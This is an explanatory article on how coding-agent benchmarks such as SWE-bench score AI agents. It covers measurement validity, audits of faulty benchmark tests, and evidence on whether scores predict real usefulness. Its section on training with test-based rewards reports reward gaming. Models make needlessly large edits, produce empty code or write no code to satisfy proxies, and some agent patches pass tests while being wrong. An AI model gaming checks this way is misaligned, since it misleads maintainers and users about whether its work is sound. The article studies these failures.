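# Passing tests and being ready for use: what benchmarks of AI agents measure and what they miss

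## How coding benchmarks score agents, and what happens before code is used

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that changes software on request. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and responds to the results, often over dozens of steps and without human help. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Most coding benchmarks use automated tests, small programs that run the changed software and check whether it behaves in a particular way. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks on which its work passes the tests.

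People who own software usually require more than passing tests before they use a change. The procedure they follow predates AI agents, and the tasks in the best-known benchmarks come from it.

### How a change gets into a project

A software project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository. Many repositories are hosted on GitHub, a website where people work on code together. Anyone who finds a bug in a public project or wants a new feature can open an issue, which GitHub defines as a suggested improvement, task or question about the repository. To resolve the issue, someone edits a parallel version of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those edits to the main version.

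GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how collaborators review a pull request. The pull request shows the diff, a line-by-line view of what the change adds and removes. Collaborators comment on specific lines, and the contributor revises the change. A maintainer, a person with the authority to accept or reject changes, then either merges the branch, making the change part of the project, or rejects it.

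Code goes through two checks before it is merged, continuous integration and code review. In continuous integration, a server builds the software and runs automated checks each time someone submits new code. GitHub's *Continuous integration* lists style checkers, security checks and functional tests among these checks, and describes a change that passes them all as ready for a team member to review or for merging. In code review, a person reads the diff and considers whether it solves the right problem in a way the project can accept. Many projects require both. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists at least one approving review and a pass on every required automated check as common rules.

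### One benchmark task, step by step

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this record of past work into a benchmark. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's test files, since programmers who fix a bug often add a test that would have caught it. The edits to test files became the scoring tests, and the rest of each change became the reference patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. The researchers ran the tests on the old code with and without the reference patch and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

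OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a short task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good one. The agent gets the SymPy repository as it stood before the human fix, along with the text of the issue. The issue reports that the function `kernS`, given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, crashes instead of returning an expression, and it includes the lines that cause the crash and the error message. The agent sees neither the tests nor the human solution. Finding the fault is a good part of the work, since the median SWE-bench task has just under 1,900 files and about 400,000 lines of code. The agent then edits the code and submits a patch, which need not resemble the human one.

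The scoring program now takes a clean copy of the old code, installs it, adds the human author's test edits and applies the agent's patch. It then runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied. Here, the fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS` returns the correct expression for the input in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, and they guard against a fix that breaks something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

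The agent resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older test scores the same as no patch.

These tests catch mistakes, including some a hurried reader might miss. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, in which one heading was badly formatted when a certain setting was on. The model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the error.

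The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original human change touched, so they do not cover the project's whole test suite. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the author of a pull request writes tests to confirm that specific change, rather than to set a standard that any valid solution would meet. Audits have found some tests that are too strict and others that are too loose. Each human change in SWE-bench also had to get past a maintainer, whereas no maintainer reads the agent's patch.

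### Why automated scoring became standard

Benchmarks use tests to grade code mostly for practical reasons. A benchmark needs tasks that are hard to do and easy to check, and Jimenez and colleagues chose coding partly because running unit tests makes checking easy. The pull requests they used already included tests, so they could build a large benchmark with little manual work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes grading by code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and grading by people as slow, expensive and often dependent on experts. To review 500 patches by hand, a research team would have to find people who know the projects, settle their disagreements, and repeat the process for the next model.

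The same guide acknowledges that grading by code can reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern, and that it lacks nuance. The original SWE-bench paper also warned that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable work, because model-written code is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Several variants followed the original. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks that are more self-contained and cost less to run. The SWE-bench site lists others that cover nine programming languages or issues with images. Two variants matter most for research on agents.

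OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It had asked 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks for vague issue texts and unfair tests. Three developers looked at each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks, and scores on them became standard in announcements of new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI stopped reporting these scores, arguing that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions and that faulty tests remained.

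OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The reference patches are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original. To keep solutions out of training data, the benchmark uses public code whose licences discourage commercial reuse and private code bought from startups. Scoring still relies on fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. However, each task comes with a written list of requirements and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect, since a sound solution under another name would otherwise fail. This makes the scoring fairer but removes much of the ambiguity that programmers normally have to resolve. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit of the tasks.

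### What the score belongs to

A language model on its own only produces text. To act as an agent it needs a harness, also called a scaffold: the prompts, the tools and the control loop that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give the example of SWE-agent, a harness with a file viewer that displays 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks for errors, and a search tool. Other harnesses have the model write several solutions and then select one. As Anthropic puts it, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets the tasks and grades them. Here, "harness" always means the part around the model.)

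Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools, computing time and feedback to bring out what a model can do. Every benchmark run involves choices about it, deliberate or not. For example, Deng and colleagues ran all their models in SWE-agent with the same default prompt and at most 50 turns. Using the same set-up for every model makes the comparison cleaner, though it may suit one model better than another. A low score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the set-up failed to bring it out.

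The same doubt applies to the quality of code that passes. An agent that ignores a project's conventions may be unable to follow them, or nobody may have asked it to. The usual benchmark run also gives the agent no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, which human contributors expect.

### From a green test run to a benefit

Programmers call a successful test run "green", after the colour many tools use to show it. After a green run, work must get through four more stages before it benefits anyone, and it can fail at any of them despite doing well at the one before.

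| Stage | How people find out | What can go wrong at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | They run the tests | The software crashes or gives a wrong result |
| A reviewer accepts the change | Someone reads the diff and may try it out | The fix is partial, insecure, or hard to maintain |
| The code is merged | The repository's history records it | The change conflicts with newer code, or the project has dropped the feature |
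| The code works in use | Users report errors, or maintainers revert (undo) the change | Real data or heavy traffic differ from the test conditions |
| Someone is better off | They measure time, cost or the quality of a service | Nobody needed the change, or checking it took longer than it saved |

Evidence further down the table takes longer to collect. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the feedback on an agent's work by speed. Test results arrive within seconds or minutes, and reviewers' requests within minutes or hours. Acceptance of the pull request, reverts, incident reports and customers' reactions take days or weeks. The researchers regard these slowest signals as the closest to the truth but the hardest to trace to any one change. A benchmark that relies only on tests therefore uses the quickest and cleanest signal, although it is the least direct evidence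 of the code's benefit.

Work is "test-passing" if it gets through the first stage, and "mergeable" if a maintainer would accept it as it stands. It is "deployable" if it is fit for its intended use without substantial further work by a person. Acceptance and merging are good evidence that a change is deployable, and successful use is better evidence, but none of them is the same as being deployable. A maintainer may decline a usable patch because somebody else's arrived first, or merge one with a fault that nobody noticed. Deployable work also doesn't have to benefit anyone. Whether further work counts as "substantial" is partly a matter of judgement. A patch that needs one misspelt comment corrected is arguably deployable, even if a strict maintainer would send it back.

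A last-mile check is any check made after the tests pass to find out whether the work could be used. Code review is the usual one. Trying the feature by hand, scanning for security holes and grading the patch against a list of criteria also count. A program can do some of these checks.

An invented case shows what such a check may turn up. A lending library manages its members with a small open-source program. In an issue, a user reports that exporting the member list to a spreadsheet crashes if a member has no phone number, and asks for an empty cell instead. The bug is in a shared function that formats phone numbers for the export, the address labels and the reminder letters. The human programmer adds two lines to that function so that it returns empty text when there is no number, and writes one test that exports two members, one without a phone number, and checks the resulting file.

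The agent copies the formatting code into the export file and adds a check for missing numbers to the copy, leaving the shared function unchanged. It also leaves in a debugging line that writes each member's details to the server's log. The new test passes because the exported file is correct, and the older export tests also pass, so the benchmark counts the task as resolved.

A maintainer would send the patch back. Labels and letters still crash for the same members, developers must now keep two copies of one formatting rule in sync, and private details are accumulating in a log. Someone who knows the program could fix all three faults in perhaps ten minutes, but only after reading the patch closely enough to notice them. This outcome is plausible, since maintainers who reviewed real test-passing patches would have refused many of them.

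## Measurement theory: why a test score and readiness for use are different properties

The agent's patch in the library example passed every test, but a maintainer would have sent it back. The tests had worked, since the exported file was correct, but it would have been a mistake to infer from them that the patch was ready to use. Psychologists and examiners have studied this kind of mistake for decades, and their field, measurement theory, has terms for the steps between a score and a conclusion.

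### Constructs, operationalisations and claims

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intelligence or an agent's skill at software engineering. To measure one, researchers need an operationalisation, a procedure that turns it into something they can count. SWE-bench operationalises skill at fixing software as the percentage of past GitHub issues on which an agent's patch passes the tests. Counting the patches that maintainers accept, or the bugs that users report afterwards, might produce a different ranking of the same agents.

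In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use "criterion" for a property that one can measure directly, such as accuracy on a given set of tasks. Inferring a construct, such as a capability, from a criterion takes an argument, which many researchers leave out. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if these were capabilities.

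Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so a test has no validity by itself. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Broader claims need more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One can reasonably infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much larger inference, because expert reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

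The same holds for code. Suppose an agent resolves 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A cautious reader might infer that it would resolve about the same share of new issues from the same 12 Python projects, assuming that the new issues resemble the old ones and that the model had not already seen the answers. To infer that maintainers would merge its patches, the reader must also assume that the tests check most of what maintainers care about. To infer that a company would save money by using the agent, the reader must further assume that the company's code resembles the code in these projects and that reviewing the patches takes less time than writing them. The inferential distance between a score and a claim grows as the claim requires more assumptions or weaker ones.

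A test score can be useful even when it is far from measuring readiness for use. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that an imperfect measurement can still support a narrower claim. They also allow that if a score reliably predicts the outcome someone cares about, that person can use it without settling which construct it measures. For example, a company that knew that SWE-bench scores predicted merge rates in its own projects would not need a theory of software engineering skill.

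### Five kinds of validity

Psychologists divide validity into several kinds, each with its own question and its own evidence. Five of them matter most for coding benchmarks.

| Kind | Question | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks and checks cover the whole construct? | A benchmark made up of bug fixes includes no design work or code review, so it covers only part of software engineering |
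| Convergent | Do different measures of the same construct agree? | Agents that pass more tests should also do better when programmers judge by hand whether the bug is gone |
| Discriminant | Is the score free of things it should not measure? | If a model scores higher because it has memorised a project's code, the score partly reflects memory |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast later outcomes? | Agents with higher scores should have more pull requests merged and fewer reverted |
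| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers who train models to pass tests may end up with models that make needlessly large edits |

Anyone can start to assess content validity by reading the tasks, but predictive validity takes far more work because someone has to record what happened to the code weeks later. Gorinova and colleagues see a failure of discriminant validity in benchmark scores because they mix the effects of the model and its harness. Benchmarks outside coding also neglect these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that only about half of the articles discussed validity and that nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

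### Tests that measure correctness badly, and good tests that people misread

Suppose the library's new test had checked only that the export finished without crashing. A patch that wrote an empty file would have passed, and the score would have overstated the number of bugs the agent could fix. A test can also reject a correct patch, for example because its error message differs by one word from the human author's. In both cases the test measures correctness badly, and a better test would fix the problem.

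The library's actual test checked the right file and gave the right result. No improvement to it would have revealed the second copy of the formatting rule, because the copy does not change the export's output. The test measures correctness well, and the error is in reading its result as a measure of usefulness.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, makes the same point about GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and criticizes how companies interpret and market the results. In a talk on the same research, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), Reuel took the 87% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and listed three conclusions people might draw from it: that the model reasons at graduate level, that it could write someone's research paper, and that it could help with school homework. Each conclusion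 needs different evidence to support it, even though all three are drawn from the same score.

Whether a test measured badly or its result was misread depends on what counts as correct behaviour. The agent's patch left the address labels and reminder letters crashing. The issue mentioned only the export, so a tester could fairly have ignored those crashes. But a tester who read the issue as being about missing phone numbers in general would have tested all three, and the patch would have failed. A tester could also write a test for private details in the log, but a test that only runs the program and checks its output will not find duplicated code, however careful the tester is.

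### What nine current coding benchmarks measure

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the benchmarks that developers now use. In October 2026, the researchers examined the nine coding benchmarks in the release reports of three leading models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. For each benchmark, they looked for the construct its creators meant to measure and the metrics used to measure it.

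| Benchmark | Tasks | Intended construct | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 long tasks written from scratch | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks written by maintainers | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate, weighted rubric score |
| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks in five categories | Too little information | Not analysed |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 tasks: answering questions, writing tests, restructuring code | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate, rubric pass rate |
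| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 issues in nine languages | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks with images or video | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 web applications to build | Web development (inferred) | Share of user workflows that succeed |

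Only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers could analyse explicitly state the construct they measure. For the other six, the researchers inferred it from the task descriptions. Seven of the eight report a pass rate. Six rely on a single main metric, while SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode add a score based on a rubric, a written list of criteria. "Software engineering" usually includes understanding requirements, designing systems, and reviewing and maintaining code, but a pass rate on finished patches gives little direct evidence about any of these.

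Berndt and colleagues write that they have identified threats to validity but have not shown that any benchmark is invalid. They did not audit how the benchmarks' creators had checked their tasks. One author assigned the labels with help from a language model, and another reader might have chosen narrower labels that a pass rate fits better. A single metric can also be adequate if the tasks behind it are varied enough, but readers need to know what the tasks are like to judge that. Of the seven benchmarks whose task data the researchers could examine, only four record each task's programming language and only two record its difficulty.

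### Inferential distance as a chain of rates

One way to make inferential distance exact is to follow an agent's work through the stages that come after the tests. Count a piece of work as useful if it passes the tests, a maintainer merges it, and it then works in use. The probability of all three is:

P(useful) = P(pass) × P(merge given pass) × P(works in use given merge)

This is true by definition and requires no assumption about causes, because each rate counts only the work that passed the previous stage. The two agents below and all their rates are hypothetical.

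| Hypothetical agent | Pass | Merge given pass | Works given merge | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 90% | 41% |

Agent A scores ten points higher than Agent B on the benchmark but five points lower on useful work. Maintainers also have more work with A, because out of 100 tasks they have to read 80 test-passing patches and reject 40 of them, compared with 70 to read and about 25 to reject from B.

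The later rates may change when the pass rate does. If A's developers raise its pass rate to 90% and the other rates stay the same, useful work rises to about 41%. But the ten newly solved tasks are probably harder than the rest, and the agent's solutions to them may be clumsier. If maintainers merge only two of those ten, useful work rises to 38%.

The formula does not count good work that fails a faulty test. If five of A's 20 failed patches were usable, the formula would miss them, and in a normal benchmark run nobody reads the failed patches to check. The formula also requires both rates to describe the same agent on the same kind of task. A pass rate usually comes from a benchmark, while a merge rate may come from public repositories, where a developer has often looked at the agent's work before deciding to submit it. Multiplying those two rates gives a figure that describes neither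 setting.

### What a chain of correlations means for ranking agents

A buyer choosing between agents wants to know whether agents with higher scores also tend to do more useful work. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, usefulness rises exactly in a straight line with the score, and at 0 there is no linear relation.

Four links connect the stages set out earlier, from passing tests to benefiting someone. Suppose each link has a strong correlation of 0.8 across agents. If every relation is linear and each stage depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply, so the correlation between test scores and benefit is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

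Let X be the test score, Y the reviewers' verdict and Z the usefulness of the work, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X and Y have correlation a, then Y equals aX plus noise. If Y and Z have correlation b, then Z equals bY plus more noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = abX plus noise, so the correlation between X and Z is ab as long as none of the noise is related to X.

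The drop in correlation from 0.8 to 0.41 makes a ranking much less reliable. If scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.8 the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen agents is also the more useful one about 80% of the time. At 0.41, this falls to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The assumption that each stage depends only on the one before may well be false. Careful agents might handle rare inputs that reviewers overlook but that both tests and users would notice, and then scores would predict usefulness better than the product suggests. Or agents might gain points through shortcuts that reviewers miss and that later fail in use, and scores would predict it worse. The general formula for two links is:

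correlation(X, Z) = ab + r × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the parts of X and Z that Y does not account for, and it can take any value from −1 to 1. If two links each have a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives 0.49 plus or minus 0.51, so the overall correlation could be anything from about −0.02 to 1. Two fairly strong links therefore do not guarantee that higher-scoring agents are more useful on average. With four links of 0.8 each, the overall correlation could be anything from about −0.84 to 1.

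The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves the limits for two links. It also shows that the product ab is the average over all possible arrangements, so it is a fair guess for someone who knows nothing else about the variables. A measured correlation well above the product is some evidence of a common cause. The practical way to narrow the range is to measure test scores and usefulness directly on the same agents.

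The correlation between test scores and usefulness also depends on which agents are compared. Suppose it is 0.8 across all agents, from the weakest to the strongest. If the leaders' scores are spread only a quarter as widely, while everything else that affects usefulness varies as much as before, the correlation among the leaders falls to about 0.32. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It matters to buyers because they usually choose among the leaders.

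Even the order of the top scores on a leaderboard may be mostly due to chance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. Among the top thirty, the median gap between neighbouring submissions was one task out of 500, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed by more than chance could explain. Internal consistency, the degree to which different tasks rank the agents in the same order, was 0.994 across all the submissions, so the benchmark could separate weak agents from strong ones. Across the top ten it was 0.475, too low to rank them reliably.

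### Evidence on whether scores predict anything else

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They define it as the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark's own tasks and their ranks on outside tasks. This is narrower than the meaning in psychology, because the outside tasks are still tests. The paper suggests three increasingly strict checks: tasks held back at random, tasks of a type that the first ranking left out, and the same tasks reworded. The researchers would accept that their worry about leaderboards was misplaced if the ranks correlated at 0.85 or above on most of these checks.

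*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 149 registered teams. The teams worked on agents for industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. On the execution track, every team had the same language model and planning prompt, and could change only the code that carried out the plan. The public leaderboard used 11 scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving new kinds of equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden results was −0.13. The public leader's score fell from 72.73% (eight of 11 scenarios) to 45.45% (five of 11).

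This evidence is weaker than "149 teams" suggests, because only 13 teams had execution results on both sets. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive correlation remains possible. The 13 teams also had only five different public scores, so many were tied in the public ranking. On the planning track, where 20 teams had both results, the correlation was 0.69, although the average score fell by 11 points. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the execution figure as only suggestive and acknowledges that it has no data connecting rankings to outcomes in deployed systems. The competition shows that one small test can fail to predict another, but it doesn't show whether either test predicts usefulness.

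Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring readiness for use in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, which draws on data from 15,000 people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. They assigned each conversation at random to one of two models and invited users to rate the result with up to five stars. They then compared the ratings with scores on seven benchmarks, each matched to a type of task. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task and gave it higher ratings overall.

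The correlations in this study are less reliable. The researchers tested whether bigger benchmark gains went with bigger gains in user ratings across the seven types of task. They report a correlation of 0.66 for the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table, but the seven pairs of figures in that table give about +0.3. With only seven points, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and their ratings reflect how satisfied they were at the time, before the code had been in use for long. All three models date from 2025.

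Star ratings arrive quickly, but later evidence might contradict them. Gorinova and colleagues describe three tiers of feedback and suggest that teams use the slowest, such as reverts and incident reports, to find out which faster signals to trust. For instance, a reviewer's checklist would be worth trusting if high marks on it were followed by fewer reverts. Doing this would test predictive validity inside a working project. The proposal is sensible, but the paper has no data on how well it performs. All six authors also work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and has a commercial interest in how people evaluate those agents.

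### How training on tests can widen the gap

Developers also train models on tests much like those in the benchmarks, which can change how scores relate to usefulness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training procedure strengthens rewarded behaviour. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a three-line fix and a thirty-line rewrite that both pass receive the same reward, so the model has no incentive to choose the shorter one. If rewriting more code makes a pass slightly more likely, training will favour the longer one, even though a reviewer has ten times as much to read.

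In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested this on small open models. They planted single-line bugs in short programs and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to fix them. With tests as the only reward, its pass rate rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but its edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed, fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. The researchers also asked the model to fix programs that had no bug. It left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards, though it broke slightly fewer of them after training.

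When Zhan and colleagues added a reward for precise and complete repairs, the same model passed 55.3% of the tasks with a precision of 64.9%, and it edited three lines per task instead of 14. The model had therefore lost precision because the earlier reward did not account for it, not because a higher pass rate required the loss. However, these tasks used planted one-line bugs with a known repair, and precision is much harder to define for a new feature that a programmer could build in several good ways.

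Other rewards have this problem too, because any single proxy leaves something out. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that models trained only on measures of code quality learned to produce empty code or comments, and that models trained on a pass-or-fail security check learned to write no code, which is always secure. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a finding that gains from optimising on one coding benchmark carried over only partly to other evaluations.

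The same ability may raise both test scores and usefulness. An agent that understands a program well is more likely to fix a bug and to fix it in the right place. The PreciseCoder results support this. Before the researchers' training, the models with four, nine and 27 billion parameters had pass rates of 36.5%, 41.2% and 72.9%, and precision of 35.8%, 43.9% and 49.8%. Pass rates and precision therefore rose together with model size, but they diverged when a single model had extra training on tests alone. Salaudeen and colleagues also observe that methods which improve results on several benchmarks have tended to help on new, real tasks. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in both size and training, so a higher benchmark score is not enough to tell which effect was stronger.

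The merge rate among test-passing patches could show whether a shared ability or optimisation against tests dominates. Researchers would give successive models the same tasks and have maintainers review the passing patches without knowing which model wrote them. The share that maintainers accept should rise with the pass rate if a shared ability dominates, and stall or fall if optimisation against tests does. The comparison has to use tasks that all the models pass, because a stronger model also passes harder tasks, where a mergeable solution is harder to write. To isolate the effect of training, a laboratory could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for passing tests and satisfying reviewers, and then compare how often maintainers accept each copy's patches.

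## Audits of benchmark tests

Benchmark tests often measure correctness badly. Several groups have checked the results and found many incorrect patches that passed and many correct ones that failed.

### SWE-bench Pro

The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI, which had been recommending the benchmark, then audited it. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests, and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

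Two separate reviews of those 286 tasks followed. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task several times inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, forming an opinion from the task text, the tests and the reference patch before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

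| Fault | What is wrong with the task | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of implementation that the task text never mentions | Too low: correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The text omits a requirement that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer | Too low: sound patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Too high: incomplete patches pass |
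| Misleading prompt | The text points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low: patches that follow the text fail |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so more broken tasks may remain. Tasks with lax tests are the most likely to have been missed, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and a lax test produces few failures.

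Models can pass broken tasks. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the first review counted only 531 sound tasks, and the engineers counted 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these may have had tests that were too easy, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task's text left out.

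### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had dropped SWE-bench Verified five months earlier for similar reasons. Top scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

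In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, show the type of each value. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a solution that uses any other name fails before any check runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the task text left out. For instance, one human-written pull request to SymPy fixed three issues. The task text describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

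An earlier estimate, made by Brand and Denain in June 2025, put the error rate for the whole benchmark lower, at 5% to 10%. They extrapolated it from 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid. OpenAI's 82 tasks exceed the top of that range even if all the unaudited tasks are sound. Different standards might explain part of the gap, although Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly to find an upper limit. They published their estimate with the research institute Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

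Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how hidden names affected agents' results on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the agent could neither read nor infer. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Removing the affected tests changed agents' scores on individual projects but left their ranking largely the same. In four other benchmarks that Ding checked, a third or more of the tasks had such gaps when the task texts were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. This suggests that benchmark designers can avoid most of these gaps.

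### Accepted patches that behave differently

Researchers have looked for lax tests by re-examining patches that passed. SWE-Bench+, an early audit of the original SWE-bench, found that 31.08% of passing patches had got through insufficient tests, according to Gorinova and colleagues. It also found that the issue text gave away the solution in 32.67% of passes. Brand and Denain dispute that giving away the solution is a flaw, since real bug reports often suggest a fix. These figures describe older agents on tasks that nobody had yet screened.

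Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 accepted patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, whereas the benchmark runs only those that the human-written reference patch changed. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. For example, one patch changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an old format. An existing test that the benchmark does not run showed that Django's decoder could no longer read the result.

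The researchers then used differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and looking for differences. A language model read the agent's patch and the reference patch, and wrote tests meant to pass with one and fail with the other. The researchers ran each test 20 times on each version and discarded those that gave inconsistent results. They found differences in 260 patches (29.6%), of which 215 had passed all the developers' own tests.

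A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, because the human programmer may have made choices that the issue did not require. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the clear errors concerned SymPy. When a certain setting was off, creating a point on a plane with integer coordinates crashed with a message that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The agent's patch stopped the crash by skipping that check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

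These counts give a rough range for the share of accepted patches that were wrong. If the 77 are typical, about 74 of the 260 are incorrect. The developers' tests caught another 23 patches that differential testing missed, which brings the total to 97, or 11% of the 877, the same estimate that Wang and colleagues reach. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide mainly because the researchers often could not tell what the right behaviour was, and more tests would not resolve that.

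### What happens when researchers strengthen the tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to find as many faulty patches as they could. They had GPT-5 write new tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified, then add tests for any lines affected by the reference patch that no test had run. Next, the model wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the original tests. If one of these patches also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to catch it.

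The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, but neighbours on that leaderboard often differed by only one task, so even a small change in score could reorder them. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so tasks that are harder for agents do not necessarily have better tests.

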